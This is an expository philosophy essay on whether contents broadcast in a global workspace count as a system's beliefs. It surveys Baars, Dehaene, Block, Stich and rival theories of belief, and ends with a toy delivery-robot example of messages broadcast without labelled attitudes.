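# What global workspace theory requires for workspace contents to count as a system's own beliefs

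## The global workspace and the question of belief

Global workspace theory is a theory of how information becomes conscious. On this theory, a mind contains many specialised processes that work side by side and largely in isolation. A piece of information becomes conscious when it wins a place in a small shared store, the global workspace, and is "broadcast", or sent to all the other processes at once. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in 1988. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Lionel Naccache later developed it into an account of particular brain circuits, and it is now one of the leading theories of consciousness.

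Global workspace theory explains how content that only one process had becomes available to the rest. Believing something takes more than having it available, because a believer also takes the content to be true. People keep many things in mind that they do not take to be true, such as the plot of a novel or the premise of an argument they mean to refute. The usual statements of the theory leave open what turns broadcast content into a belief, and whether broadcasting plays any part in this.

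### How the workspace works

Baars (1988), in *A Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, started by comparing what people do consciously with similar things they do without awareness. In one of his examples, listeners hear the fragment "They all rose" and then decide whether a string of letters is an English word. For the first few hundred milliseconds, the fragment helps them recognize "stood" no more than "flower", even though "rose" has to be a verb in that sentence. The process that looks up word meanings runs by itself and ignores the rest of the sentence. Baars concluded that the mind contains many such specialized processes, each fast and reliable in a narrow domain but of little use outside it. They can run in parallel and contradict one another without harm.

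Conscious processing, by contrast, is slow and prone to error, and it deals with one thing at a time. People who glance at a scatter of unrelated objects can take in about four to six of them. Someone looking at a Necker cube, a line drawing that has two readings in depth, sees one reading or the other, never a mixture. But the range of consciousness is enormous, since almost any content can become conscious and any two conscious contents can be related to each other.

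Baars explains both sets of facts by asking readers to imagine an auditorium full of experts with a problem that none of them can solve alone. Each speaks a technical jargon that the others only partly follow. Nobody is in charge, and the experts compete or form coalitions to write messages on one large blackboard at the front. Anyone who understands a message can react to it.

In rough outline, specialised processes in the mind work on their own material and produce candidate messages. Other processes add support to a candidate or take it away, and a candidate with enough support enters the workspace and stays there until a rival displaces it or it loses support. *Global workspace dynamics* (Baars, Franklin and Ramsøy, 2013) puts the workspace's capacity at only one to four unrelated items. The workspace then broadcasts its content, which the paper compares to sounding a fire alarm. The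 alarm goes to a whole community because nobody can know beforehand who will need to respond, and each recipient interprets it in the light of local conditions. The processes that receive and use the content, such as speech, planning and memory, are its consumer systems. Their responses supply new candidates, and the cycle starts again.

More recent authors have boiled this down to four conditions. Two works on whether artificial systems could be conscious or matter morally, *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) and *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024), give them in nearly the same words:

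1. Modules: several specialised systems that can operate in parallel.
2. A bottleneck: a workspace of limited capacity, with selective attention governing what gets in.
3. Global broadcast: the contents of the workspace are available to all the modules.
4. State-dependent attention: what is already in the workspace helps to determine what enters next, so that the system can query one module after another in the course of a complex task.

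Mental arithmetic shows why the last condition matters. To work out 9 × 325 ÷ 4 in their head, a person has to get 2,925, hold on to it, and let it determine the next step. A workspace that only broadcast whichever signal was strongest could not do this.

None of the four workspace conditions mentions belief. The same two lists do mention it under higher-order theories, which tie consciousness to a system's monitoring of its own states. One condition there is agency guided by "a general belief-formation and action selection system". Because the lists set out what each theory requires for consciousness, this placement is not evidence that workspace contents cannot be beliefs. It does show that a system could meet every workspace condition while the question of whether it believes anything remained open.

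### From the blackboard to the brain

Baars took the idea of a blackboard from computer science. In the 1970s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a family of speech-recognition programs around one. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, describe a version with a 1,000-word vocabulary that interpreted 90 per cent of its test sentences correctly. Independent programs called knowledge sources each monitored for situations they could handle, and they communicated through a shared database, the blackboard. One would add a possible syllable, another a word containing it, and a third a phrase containing the word. If it was unclear from the sound whether the speaker had said "till" or "tell", both could stay on the blackboard as competing hypotheses.

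Each hypothesis carried a credibility rating, an estimate of how likely it was to be correct, which depended on its fit with the acoustic data and with neighbouring hypotheses. In an earlier account of the design, *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving*, Erman and Lesser explain that explicit links between hypotheses represented the inferences that the knowledge sources had made. The original blackboard therefore held messages together with some measure of whether each was true and some record of what it was based on.

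Baars's adaptation can instead assign each candidate message a level of activation, which shows how likely the message is to become conscious. A message's activation may well match its credibility. For example, Baars imagines a conversation in which processors for vocabulary, syntax and meaning decipher the sentence "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream". There, the support for a reading follows its plausibility because every processor is working on what the speaker said. But a vivid daydream can have a great deal of activation and no credibility.

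The neuronal version of the theory dates from papers by Dehaene and Changeux in 1998 and by Dehaene and Naccache in 2001. In his 2026 lecture *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, Dehaene identifies the workspace with neurons in the prefrontal cortex and other associative areas, whose long fibres connect distant parts of the brain. An early computer simulation applied the model to the Stroop test, in which a person must name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Simulated workspace neurons amplified the processing of the colour and suppressed that of the word. They were most active while the task took effort and became less active as it became routine.

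In this version, conscious access corresponds to an event called ignition. A stimulus first sends an unconscious wave of activity forward through the sensory areas, and the size of the wave rises smoothly with the strength of the stimulus. Ignition may follow abruptly, roughly a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears. Higher areas send signals back down to the sensory areas, which in turn drive the higher areas harder. Once this loop passes a threshold, the activity spreads across the whole network and sustains itself, so it can outlast the stimulus. Below the threshold, workspace neurons respond briefly and fall silent, and the person reports nothing. Even a strong stimulus can fail to ignite the network when attention is elsewhere; Dehaene calls such a stimulus preconscious. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*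 that most workspace theorists accept this all-or-nothing picture, though Daniel Dennett's rival account of consciousness as "fame in the brain" allows for degrees.

In the simulations, ignition can occur without a stimulus, and Dehaene links these spontaneous ignitions to the stream of thought that William James described. This matters for belief because the same kind of event brings both sights and passing fancies into the workspace, so ignition alone does not distinguish them.

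### Access consciousness

Much of the philosophical discussion uses a distinction that Ned Block introduced in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995). Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state, such as feeling pain or seeing red. A state is access conscious, on Block's definition, if having it makes a representation of its content "poised for use as a premise in reasoning", for the rational control of action, and for the rational control of speech. These three conditions are jointly sufficient, but Block does not treat the control of speech as necessary, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

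Blindsight is a case the definition excludes. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex insist that they see nothing in part of the visual field, yet guess well above chance whether an X or an O has appeared there. The information affects the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it or act on it of his own accord, so Block counts it as access unconscious. He then imagines a "superblindsighter" who has learned to prompt himself, so that the knowledge that there is an X pops into his thoughts without any visual experience. This person would have access to the visual information without the phenomenal consciousness that normally accompanies it. Block does not claim that any such person exists.

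Global workspace theory closely fits the notion of access consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reports that some regard it as a theory of access consciousness alone, which would leave open why broadcast should come with any experience. Daniel Stoljar recounts in *In Praise of Poise* that Block soon gave up "poised" and redefined access consciousness in terms of global broadcast, a notion he took from Baars. The problem with "poised" was that a thought can be ready for use while a person's mind is wholly on something else. Phenomenal consciousness can mostly be set aside for the question of belief, because people have many beliefs that they are not experiencing at the moment, and the superblindsighter seems to believe that there is an X without any experience of seeing it.

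Access is closer to belief than the architecture alone is, because believers reason from premises, but its definition does not require belief. Block's standard examples of access-conscious states are thoughts, beliefs and desires, and someone who wants rain does not thereby believe that it is raining. Premises need not be believed either, since a mathematician can assume the opposite of a theorem to derive a contradiction. In Block's account of ordinary blindsight, the patient can use the information about the X as a premise once he is in "the quite distinct state of hearing and believing his own guess". Belief is a further state here, which the patient reaches by hearing his guess.

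### The snake on the path

Suppose the content "there is a snake on the path" enters a walker's workspace. She may have seen the snake. She may be remembering what another walker told her that morning, picturing a snake to frighten herself, or supposing there is one to work out which way she would run. Or she may be afraid that there is one, without having made up her mind. Her attitude toward the content differs in each case, though the content is the same.

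All five cases can satisfy the four workspace conditions: the content wins out over its rivals, occupies the limited store, reaches speech, memory and planning, and can influence what comes next. Baars clearly intends this breadth, since his list of conscious contents includes images, dreams and inner speech as well as perceptions. The theory can explain how a representation of the snake became available to the walker's planning, but this does not explain why she believes that the snake is there in some of these cases and not in others.

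It is also unclear who holds the belief. In everyday speech the believer is the walker, but the theory describes a population of processes with no central executive, each of which interprets the broadcast in its own way. Her motor system may prepare a jump while her memory records the episode as a daydream. Block makes access depend on what a representation does within a system, so the answer may depend on which system we consider. Baars did propose that conscious contents interact with an implicit self-system, a background of unconscious frames that shape experience, but he offered this as a property of conscious events in addition to broadcast.

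One of two broad answers treats the workspace as a router that selects a content and delivers it wherever it might be useful for report and control. Dehaene describes conscious access as "a global and flexible routing system" and puts self-monitoring on a separate level. A router can deliver a rumour as well as a confirmed report, so delivery does not establish which of the two a content is. On this view, the contents themselves are not the system's beliefs. Any believing happens in the states that feed the workspace or in what the consumer systems do with a content after it arrives.

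The other answer is that the workspace is the basis of an inferential agent, a system that draws conclusions from contents it takes to be true and gives them up when their support fails. Its defenders can point to the blackboard, where knowledge sources built hypotheses out of other hypotheses, and to the fourth condition, which lets a system reason step by step. They can also point to a puzzle that Baars borrows, about a man on a mountain who points at the sun at dawn and again at sundown. The puzzle shows that educated people hold contradictory beliefs about the sun and the earth. The contradiction is harmless while it is unconscious, but once it becomes conscious, Baars writes, "then we are in trouble". This makes little sense if the workspace is only a channel, because conflicting messages are a problem only for someone who accepts both.

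Both camps can accept the same account of ignition and broadcast, and can agree that a walker who sees a snake in good light will normally believe it is there. They disagree about what the workspace contributes to that belief. If the routing view is right, one could describe everything the workspace does and still not know whether the walker believes the snake is there. On the inferential view, the answer must depend on how she uses the content once it is in the workspace. She would need to combine it with what else she knows, so that she warns the person behind her and wonders about the dog, and to drop those conclusions when the snake turns out to be a length of hose.

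## What a state must do to be a belief

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude of taking something to be the case. Most beliefs are mundane, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk, neither of which requires reflection. People believe propositions. A proposition is roughly what a sentence states, so the English "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. In some models of the brain, "belief" means only a probability distribution over possible states of the world (Albarracin and Pitliya, *The nature of beliefs and believing*, 2022).

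Philosophers broadly agree on this much, but they disagree about what makes it true that a person believes something. On some accounts, the workspace is the wrong place to look for beliefs.

### Standing beliefs and occurrent judgements

A person has far more beliefs than the workspace can hold at once, so most of them must be outside it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Harry thinks that plaid ties are hideous. The thought seldom crosses his mind, but he has the belief even when he is asleep, so it is a standing belief. When he notices a plaid tie and thinks "hideous", he makes an occurrent judgement, which many authors call an occurrent belief.

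On the simplest account, memory stores a representation, and the belief becomes occurrent when the person retrieves it. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) describe retrieval as bringing the content into working memory, which is close to saying that it enters the workspace. The workspace would then hold beliefs while they are in use.

But an occurrent judgement does not always produce a standing belief. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, describes a driver called Ben who reads an email saying that the bridge on his way to work is shut for a month. He realises at once that he will have to take another route, but he drives to the bridge on each of the next two mornings. While Ben was reading the email, the news was presumably in his workspace, and he took it to be true. It then failed to guide him as a belief about his route should.

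The opposite worry is that standing beliefs might exist only when someone looks for them. Mendelovici, in *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, compares this to the light in a refrigerator, which is on whenever anyone opens the door. We cannot rule this out by introspection, because we find only occurrent beliefs that way. She thinks people do have standing beliefs, but only because they ascribe them to themselves.

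A workspace content is temporary, so it can be at most an occurrent judgement. Whether the system also has a standing belief depends on what remains after another content replaces that one.

### Representations with the right role

Most philosophers of mind accept some form of the representational account, on which a walker believes that there is a snake on the path if she has an internal representation with that content and it plays the right causal role. Jerry Fodor, the account's most influential defender, held that such representations are sentences in a "language of thought", an inner code with its own vocabulary and grammar. Eric Mandelbaum and Jake Quilty-Dunn have defended the account more recently. People in this tradition often say that a believer has the sentence in her "belief box". According to Mandelbaum and Ballarini, the box is only a metaphor for the difference between believing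 something and supposing or imagining it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia lists four causal relations that philosophers often treat as typical of belief. Looking at something in good conditions tends to make a person believe it is there, and so does reasoning from premises that imply it is there. The belief combines with her desires to produce intentions, and it leads her to say the thing is there when she is being sincere.

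Much of this resembles what a workspace makes possible, but other attitudes, such as supposing, share a good deal of belief's role. Unlike a walker who believes that there is a snake, one who merely supposes it warns nobody, does not remember the snake as a fact, and abandons the train of thought when the exercise is over. A representationalist therefore has to examine what the consumer systems do with the content they receive from the workspace.

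Some representationalists, such as Mandelbaum, expect psychology to discover the full role of belief, including parts that common sense has missed. Mandelbaum and Ballarini describe experiments in which researchers give some smokers cigarettes with nicotine and others cigarettes without it, then tell half of each group that their cigarettes contain nicotine and the other half that they don't. Believing that they were getting nicotine reduced the smokers' cravings more than the nicotine itself did. If beliefs have effects this specific, only experiments can establish how far workspace contents share them.

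No main version of representationalism counts every representation in the head as a belief. Schwitzgebel, who rejects the view, points out that the early visual system contains representations that nobody believes, and that representationalists generally require some broader integration. Broadcast looks like a good way to provide that integration.

### Belief as a pattern

Schwitzgebel (2002) thinks the search for an inner item is a mistake. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* compares believing something to having a hot temper, which is nothing more than being prone to flare up at small provocations and slow to cool down. Similarly, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to look there when she wants one, to say so if asked, to feel surprise if the fridge is empty, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. To believe it is to fit this "dispositional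 stereotype" well enough. The stereotype covers conscious experience and thought as well as behaviour.

No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief, and circumstances can explain why a believer fails to act as expected. For example, Joe may believe there is beer in his fridge but not say so because he is stingy. A feeling of assent is not enough to establish belief either, because people sometimes assent to sentences they do not really understand, or deceive themselves.

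On this account, having the thought "there is a snake on the path" broadcast in one's mind is one of many things the believer is disposed to experience, and it is an unreliable symptom of the belief. Schwitzgebel's main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet the black students in her class never look bright to her, and a good essay from one of them surprises her more than it would from a white student. Her egalitarian judgement is conscious, she can report it, and she reasons from it in debate. Schwitzgebel concludes that it is not quite right to say either that she believes all races are equally intelligent or that she does not.

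Tamar Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman disagree about Juliet, holding that people in her position believe what they judge to be true on reflection. Gendler calls the automatic reactions "aliefs" and argues that they change with habit, whereas beliefs change with evidence. Schwitzgebel replies that habits often respond quickly to evidence, as when someone parks in a new place and sets off in the right direction without thinking, while sincere opinions can be very hard to change. The workspace is a good guide to what Juliet believes if Gendler and Zimmerman are right, but if Schwitzgebel is right, someone could read everything that passed through it during a debate and still be wrong about what she believes.

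The dispute between representationalism and dispositionalism is unresolved. A person who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and it seems implausible that she has stored each of these beliefs separately. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, counts this among the main problems for representationalism. Representationalists can answer that she stores one belief and quickly derives the others when she needs them. Older dispositional accounts tried to define each belief by the behaviour it produces, but a person who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. Schwitzgebel avoids this difficulty by including other mental states in his description of a belief, so his account no longer explains belief in wholly non-mental terms.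 Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that his changes to the older accounts fail.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett also looks for belief in patterns, but ones that an observer can use to predict what a system will do. On his view, a system has beliefs if treating it as having beliefs and desires, which he calls the intentional stance, captures patterns in its behaviour that two other methods would miss. One method uses physics, as when an observer predicts a diver's path. The other uses what a thing is for, as when an observer predicts from the function of hearts that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. Neither helps much with Heddy, who is boarding up her windows, making phone calls and buying provisions. Her conduct makes sense once the observer supposes that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to be safe.

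Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On the first, whether someone has a belief is an internal matter of fact, like whether they have a virus. On the second, it is more like whether they have style, and the answer depends partly on what one is interested in. Philosophers call the second view interpretationism. On this view, the walker can have a belief about the snake even if nothing inside her is that belief. An interpretationist asks whether the whole system behaves as a believer would, rather than whether a particular content of the workspace is a belief.

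Dennett describes a chess program that follows many specific strategies and, as a result, nearly always tries to get its queen out early. An observer can predict its play by attributing to it the belief that it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the program represents this. Reading the program's memory would not reveal the "belief", because it is in the pattern of play.

Conversely, a content might circulate in a workspace without affecting the system's behavior enough for anyone to attribute the belief to it. A system can also have beliefs without having a workspace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who arrives in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. It seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, whatever is going on inside his head.

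Interpretationism therefore makes it less important whether the workspace is a router or the basis of an inferential agent. A router could be part of a believer if the system around it behaved like a believer. The drawback is that sufficiently complicated chess machines may have beliefs, as Dennett accepts. There may also be cases in which two incompatible interpretations fit equally well, so that there is no fact about what the system believes.

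### Aiming at the truth

The walker makes a mistake if she believes there is a snake on an empty path, but not if she only imagines one. Some philosophers think that being open to this kind of error is part of what makes a state a belief. Nishi Shah and David Velleman argue that to think of an attitude as a belief is to think of it as correct if and only if its content is true. Velleman had earlier held that believing, supposing and imagining all involve regarding a proposition as true in some way, and that belief differs in aiming to get the truth right. The person need not intend this, because the way her cognitive systems regulate the attitude can give it that aim.

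Broadcast is not enough to make a state a belief, because a fantasy can meet all the workspace conditions and is not defective if it is false. For a state to count as a belief, the person or a mechanism such as perception must also control its content in a way that works to keep it true.

However, a state is not a belief just because it has a function it can fail to perform. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down towards water with less oxygen. Fred Dretske regarded these magnets as representing the direction of safe water, so a magnet that pointed the wrong way would be failing to perform its function. He still denied that the bacteria have full-fledged beliefs, because they lack an integrated set of such representational systems and do not acquire them by learning.

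The truth-norm account gives one necessary condition for belief, so it can be combined with most of the other accounts. Its defenders disagree about how much the norm requires. Nick Zangwill argues that anyone who believes that P, and that P implies Q, *ought* to believe that Q. This is a stronger claim than saying that people typically will believe it. Grace Helton and Carolina Flores argue that a believer must be able to update the belief rationally.

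The lawyer in an example from L. Jonathan Cohen has no such aim. She accepts that her client is innocent, meaning she uses this as a premise in everything she plans and argues in court, but she does not believe it. For Cohen, belief is a disposition to feel that something is true, and people have little control over it. Acceptance is a policy that a person can adopt at will for a particular purpose. The lawyer's policy lapses outside the courtroom, where she might well not trust her client.

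Cohen's lawyer is a harder case for workspace theory than someone who is merely supposing. Over several weeks of trial, the content "my client is innocent" guides her reasoning, speech and actions, so it easily meets Block's conditions for access consciousness even though she does not believe it. A person can also believe something without accepting it. In an example from Michael Bratman, someone may believe that a ladder is stable but not accept this as a basis for climbing until she has checked, because a fall would be so bad.

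### Information below the level of belief

All the states so far have been ones that a person can think about. Many states that carry information are not like this, and *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (Stich 1978) gives the standard account of why they are not beliefs. Stich starts with grammar. After a few examples, people with no training can sort new sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical ones very consistently, but they cannot say how. If their minds store the rules of their language, those rules help to produce their beliefs about sentences, but Stich thinks it obvious that ordinary speakers do not believe the rules. He calls states like these stored rules subdoxastic, from the Greek word for belief.

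Stich identifies two features that separate beliefs from subdoxastic states. The first is access. People can normally become conscious of what they believe and report it, but speakers cannot do this with the rules of their grammar.

The second mark is inferential integration. Given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help to produce almost any other. Suppose a linguist believes that if a certain rule is part of English grammar, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If she also believes that the rule is part of English grammar, she will probably infer that Chomsky is mistaken. But if the rule is only stored in her language system, she will not draw this conclusion, even though her mind contains the information she needs. The stored rule can lead to beliefs about particular sentences, but to few others.

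Another of Stich's examples is an experiment in which Eckhard Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a young woman, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched picture but could not say why, and most could not identify any difference. Some part of their visual system must have registered the pupil size. If someone had asked about the pupils, some of the men might have noticed. Stich thinks the question would have caused them to form a new belief, rather than reminding them of one they already had, because until then the information could not combine with their other beliefs. For example, a man who believed that the earlobes were also bigger in the retouched picture would not have concluded that several features were enlarged.

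Stich ends by asking why the two marks go together. He suspects this is not a coincidence, but offers no mechanism. Global workspace theory provides an obvious candidate, because broadcasting the information about the pupils would make it available for report and inference at once. This is some of the best support for thinking the workspace has a role in belief.

This support has limits. A post on the Brains blog that shares Stich's title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, asks readers to imagine a person who is conscious of a principle of syntax and inclined to judge that it is true. She also believes that if the principle is true then Chomsky is mistaken, yet she has no tendency to infer that he is. She has access to the principle but has not integrated it with her other beliefs. A workspace could produce such a case, since sending a content to reasoning processes does not guarantee that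 they will use it. More ordinary failures of integration may be common. Mandelbaum has defended the view that people store their beliefs in separate fragments, which would allow someone to update one belief and leave closely related ones unchanged. Access and integration also both fit the lawyer's acceptance of her client's innocence, so a state can have both marks without being a belief.

Gilbert Harman counted far more states as beliefs. He argued that the visual system infers how far away things are from cues such as overlapping surfaces, and that whatever serves as data for inference is in some sense believed, so that even stimulations of the retina are beliefs. Stich agrees that such inferences probably occur, but rejects the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference. If Harman were right, the specialised processes would contain many beliefs before anything reached the workspace.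 Stich's position is stronger, because accepting Harman's would only mean that we needed a new word for the states that people can report and freely reason from.

### Why propositions, and why parts

Inference is also the main reason for thinking that a belief needs propositional content. A belief can be true or false, or serve as a premise, only if it represents something as being the case. Ordinary language also supports this view. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich observes that people standardly report beliefs by putting one sentence inside another, as in "she believes that there is a snake on the path".

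Having such a content seems to require parts that can be recombined. Gareth Evans made this a condition of having thoughts at all. According to his generality constraint, anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G". A walker who can think that the snake is still and that the dog is hungry must also be able to think that the snake is hungry, even if she has no reason to believe it. If she couldn't, it would be doubtful that she was thinking about the snake rather than reacting to a whole scene.

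The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a kind of mind that would fail this test. It has one internal state for detecting that P is true and another for detecting that P and Q are both true, and the two states have nothing in common. It could respond correctly to both situations, but nothing in its second state would correspond to P. Fodor made the related observation that anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. He took this to be a fact about minds and explained it by the language of thought. Evans's constraint is instead a condition on what counts as a thought, whatever explains how a mind meets it.

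Neither point shows that beliefs must be sentences. Someone who can draw a map with the river north of the mountain can redraw it with the mountain north of the river. Maps also handle some changes better than sentences do, since moving the mountain alters its distance from everything else at once. But they are worse at leaving details unspecified. It is easy to say that there are some lakes east of the mountain, but hard to draw them without settling how many there are and where.

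Images and some other workspace contents may lack this sort of structure, and Peter Carruthers argues that the workspace only ever broadcasts sensory material. Even a sentence in inner speech may have less content than it seems to. A small child can repeat "Daddy is a doctor" long before she understands it, and at some stage it is best to say that she half believes it. Similarly, Mendelovici suggests that when a philosopher thinks that the mental supervenes on the physical (roughly, that there can be no mental difference without a physical one), she may be conscious only of the word "supervenes" and an image of one thing above another. The rest of the belief's content would then have to come from outside her consciousness, and presumably from outside the workspace too.

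### Five requirements

These accounts suggest five requirements that a broadcast content might have to meet to be a system's belief. The content must be of a suitable kind, and the system must take it to be true. The system must be able to draw conclusions from it and revise it. The belief must have an owner, and the owner may need a first-person epistemic perspective, a standpoint of its own on what is true. The accounts differ over which requirements they impose and whether these apply to the content or to the whole system.

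| | Representational | Dispositional | Interpretationist | Truth-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable content | Required of the inner state, usually with recombinable parts | Required of the belief, but not of any inner state | Comes from the best interpretation of the system's conduct | Required, since the belief must be capable of truth |
| Taking it to be true | Required, as part of the causal role | Sincere assent counts towards belief but does not settle it | Shows in acting as if it were true | Required, and the attitude must be correct only if the content is true |
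| Inference and revision | Required, as part of the causal role | Typical of belief, but no single inference is essential | Required of the system as a whole | Required on some versions |
| An owner | Some integration beyond a single subsystem | The person who has the dispositions | The system whose conduct the observer interprets | Whoever or whatever regulates the attitude for truth |
| A first-person perspective | Not required | Not required, though inner speech and feelings count | Not required by Dennett | Required only for thinking of one's attitudes as beliefs |

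The last requirement has the fewest supporters, because most of these accounts allow infants and animals to have beliefs. Donald Davidson, another interpretationist, is the main exception, since he held that a believer must have the concept of belief. Shah and Velleman's claim, which is easily mistaken for his, concerns what someone must grasp to think of an attitude as a belief. A creature that never thinks about its own attitudes could still meet Velleman's earlier condition if its perception and memory worked to keep those attitudes true.

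## The argument that broadcast is only routing

People who think that the workspace only routes information can put their case in four steps:

1. To be in the workspace is to be available to many consumer systems.
2. Availability is neutral between attitudes. A content can be available whether the system believes it, supposes it, imagines it or wants it to be true.
3. Believing is an attitude.
4. So being in the workspace does not make a content believed.

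The conclusion follows from the premises, but it establishes only that being in the workspace is not enough to make something a belief. Some workspace contents could still be beliefs for a further reason, and the workspace may do more than route them.

### What the premises claim

On most versions of the theory, premise 1 is close to a definition. Schwitzgebel gives the example of recalling that Zhuangzi was an ancient Chinese philosopher. Someone who recalls this might say it aloud, type it, use it as a premise, form an image of Zhuangzi, try to memorise it for an exam, or use it to decipher a handwritten note. For a thought to be in the workspace is for it to be available for a wide range of uses like these. Not all of them require her to think the thought is true, since she could memorise it for the exam while suspecting that the textbook is wrong.

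Dehaene (2026) says that the workspace evolved to select and broadcast "a relevant piece of information", which the person can then report. But information can be relevant without being true. For example, the possibility of cancer is relevant to a patient with a lump before anyone knows whether the lump is cancerous.

Premise 2 requires only that broadcasting a content does not settle which attitude comes with it, so contents may already come with attitudes when they reach the workspace. *Reflective analysis on empirical theories in consciousness* (Pae, 2025) explains that Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, held that what a conscious act is about cannot be separated from the kind of act it is. On this view, nobody first has a snake in mind without any attitude and then adds fear or belief. If Husserl was right, it is a mistake to picture the workspace as carrying messages without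 attitudes, which the consumer systems then add, but premise 2 can still be true.

Baars's own account of what can be conscious supports the premise. *In the Theatre of Consciousness* (Baars 1997) lists "explicit beliefs about oneself and the world" alongside imagery, inner speech, intentions and expectations. Baars also thinks people can broadcast questions. When someone asks herself what 20 × 13 is, the answer appears after a short pause, without further conscious work. Baars compares this to an actor who calls out a question from the stage so that specialists in the dark auditorium can work on it. The workspace broadcasts the question just as it broadcasts the answer, 260, even though a question is not something anyone can believe.

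### Imagery, supposition and a known illusion

Mental images can be as widely available as perceptions. Carruthers, in *The Global Workspace*, includes them among the states that people can report, plan with, draw inferences from and remember. Shanahan (2010), in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, explains how an image could do all this without being mistaken for the real thing. He thinks our inner life comes from a workspace combined with an internal loop, in which the brain's sensory and motor areas activate each other without outside stimulus or bodily movement. This lets a person rehearse an action and find out how she feels about the likely result. Someone deciding whether to jump over a stream can picture herself landing short. She may well act on the image, but she does not believe that she is in the water.

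Imagery is an imperfect test because an imagined stream is usually fainter and less detailed than a real one, so the two contents may differ. Supposition avoids this problem. Suppose a couple reviewing their budget ask what would happen if their rent rose by a tenth. They work out that they would have to move, talk it over, and remember the conversation afterwards. If they then get a letter confirming the increase, they are considering the same proposition as before, and most of their reasoning still holds, but now they start looking for a flat. The content was already available to them before the letter came, and the letter changed how they use it.

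The Müller-Lyer illusion is a harder case for anyone who thinks that broadcast is enough for belief. Two lines are equal in length, but one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has fins that splay outwards. The line with the splayed fins looks longer, even to someone who has measured both. She is conscious of the lines as unequal, and she can describe this, remember it and wonder what causes it, yet she believes that they are equal. Unlike the couple, she has not chosen to entertain the content, because her visual system presents it to her as the way things are. If broadcast were enough for belief, she would believe that the lines were unequal whenever she looked at them.

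One could object that the content entering her workspace is that the lines *look* unequal, and that she believes this. She probably does, but that belief is about her experience, and a child who has never thought about appearances can also see the lines as unequal. Besides, before she measured the lines, seeing them this way led her to believe that they *were* unequal. Measuring them changed her belief but not how she sees them.

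Experimental evidence also suggests that conscious access leaves open how a content is used. Dennett (2000), in *Are we Explaining Consciousness Yet?*, discusses a study in which Debner and Jacoby briefly flashed a word, then showed people the beginning of a word and asked them to complete it with any word *except* the flashed one. After "reason", for example, they could turn "rea" into "ready" or "really". People who were aware of the flashed word could follow the instruction, but when the flash was too brief for awareness, they tended to give the word they were told to avoid. People who had the information consciously could thus avoid the response it otherwise prompted. The study does not test belief, however, since people who saw the word presumably believed that it had appeared.

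### Five programs and one message

A toy example shows what can go wrong when a system broadcasts a content without settling how to treat it. The example is a delivery robot that runs on five programs. The camera program describes what is in front of the robot, the map program plans routes, the memory program stores and retrieves records, the speech program talks to people, and the motor program drives the wheels. All five run at the same time and share a slot that holds one message. They bid for the slot, and the highest bidder's message goes to every program. The current message also raises the bids of programs that have something related to post. The robot therefore meets the four workspace conditions, which are modules, a bottleneck, global broadcast and state-dependent attention.

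One Thursday morning, the message in the slot is "The bridge is closed". Nothing in the message shows whether it is a report, a forecast or a question. The camera program may have posted it after detecting a barrier. The memory program may have posted it as a forecast for Friday, because the bridge has closed for repairs on each of the last four Fridays. Or someone at the depot may have asked whether the bridge is closed, and the speech program may have posted it so that the other programs could look for the answer.

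Suppose that each program has a single fixed way of responding:

| Program | Response to the message | If it is a report | If it is a forecast for Friday | If it is a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Looks for a barrier | Repeats a check it has just made | Looks a day too early | Does what the question calls for |
| Map | Removes the bridge from its routes | Finds a usable route | Sends Thursday's deliveries the long way round | Changes the route without evidence |
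| Memory | Stores "bridge closed on Thursday" | Stores a correct record | Stores a false record | Stores a record with no basis |
| Speech | Tells people that the bridge is closed | Gives a useful warning | Misleads people about Thursday | Repeats the question as if it were the answer |
| Motor | Stops before the bridge | Avoids the barrier | Stops at an open bridge | Stops without evidence |

The robot's state-dependent attention makes the question especially troublesome. The speech program posts the question, and the memory program stores it as a fact. Because the question in the slot has raised the bids of programs with anything to post about the bridge, the memory program wins the next round with its new record, "The bridge is closed". The speech program then tells the person who asked that the bridge is closed, although the robot's only basis for this is their question. If the bridge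 is out of the camera's sight, nothing corrects the mistake.

An engineer could fix the robot by labeling each message as a report, a forecast or a question, by making the programs respond differently depending on where a message came from, or by having the map program wait for the camera program before it removes a bridge. All of these fixes would change how the programs respond to messages, since even the labels would achieve nothing if the programs ignored them. The broadcast was already working, because every program received every message that won the slot.

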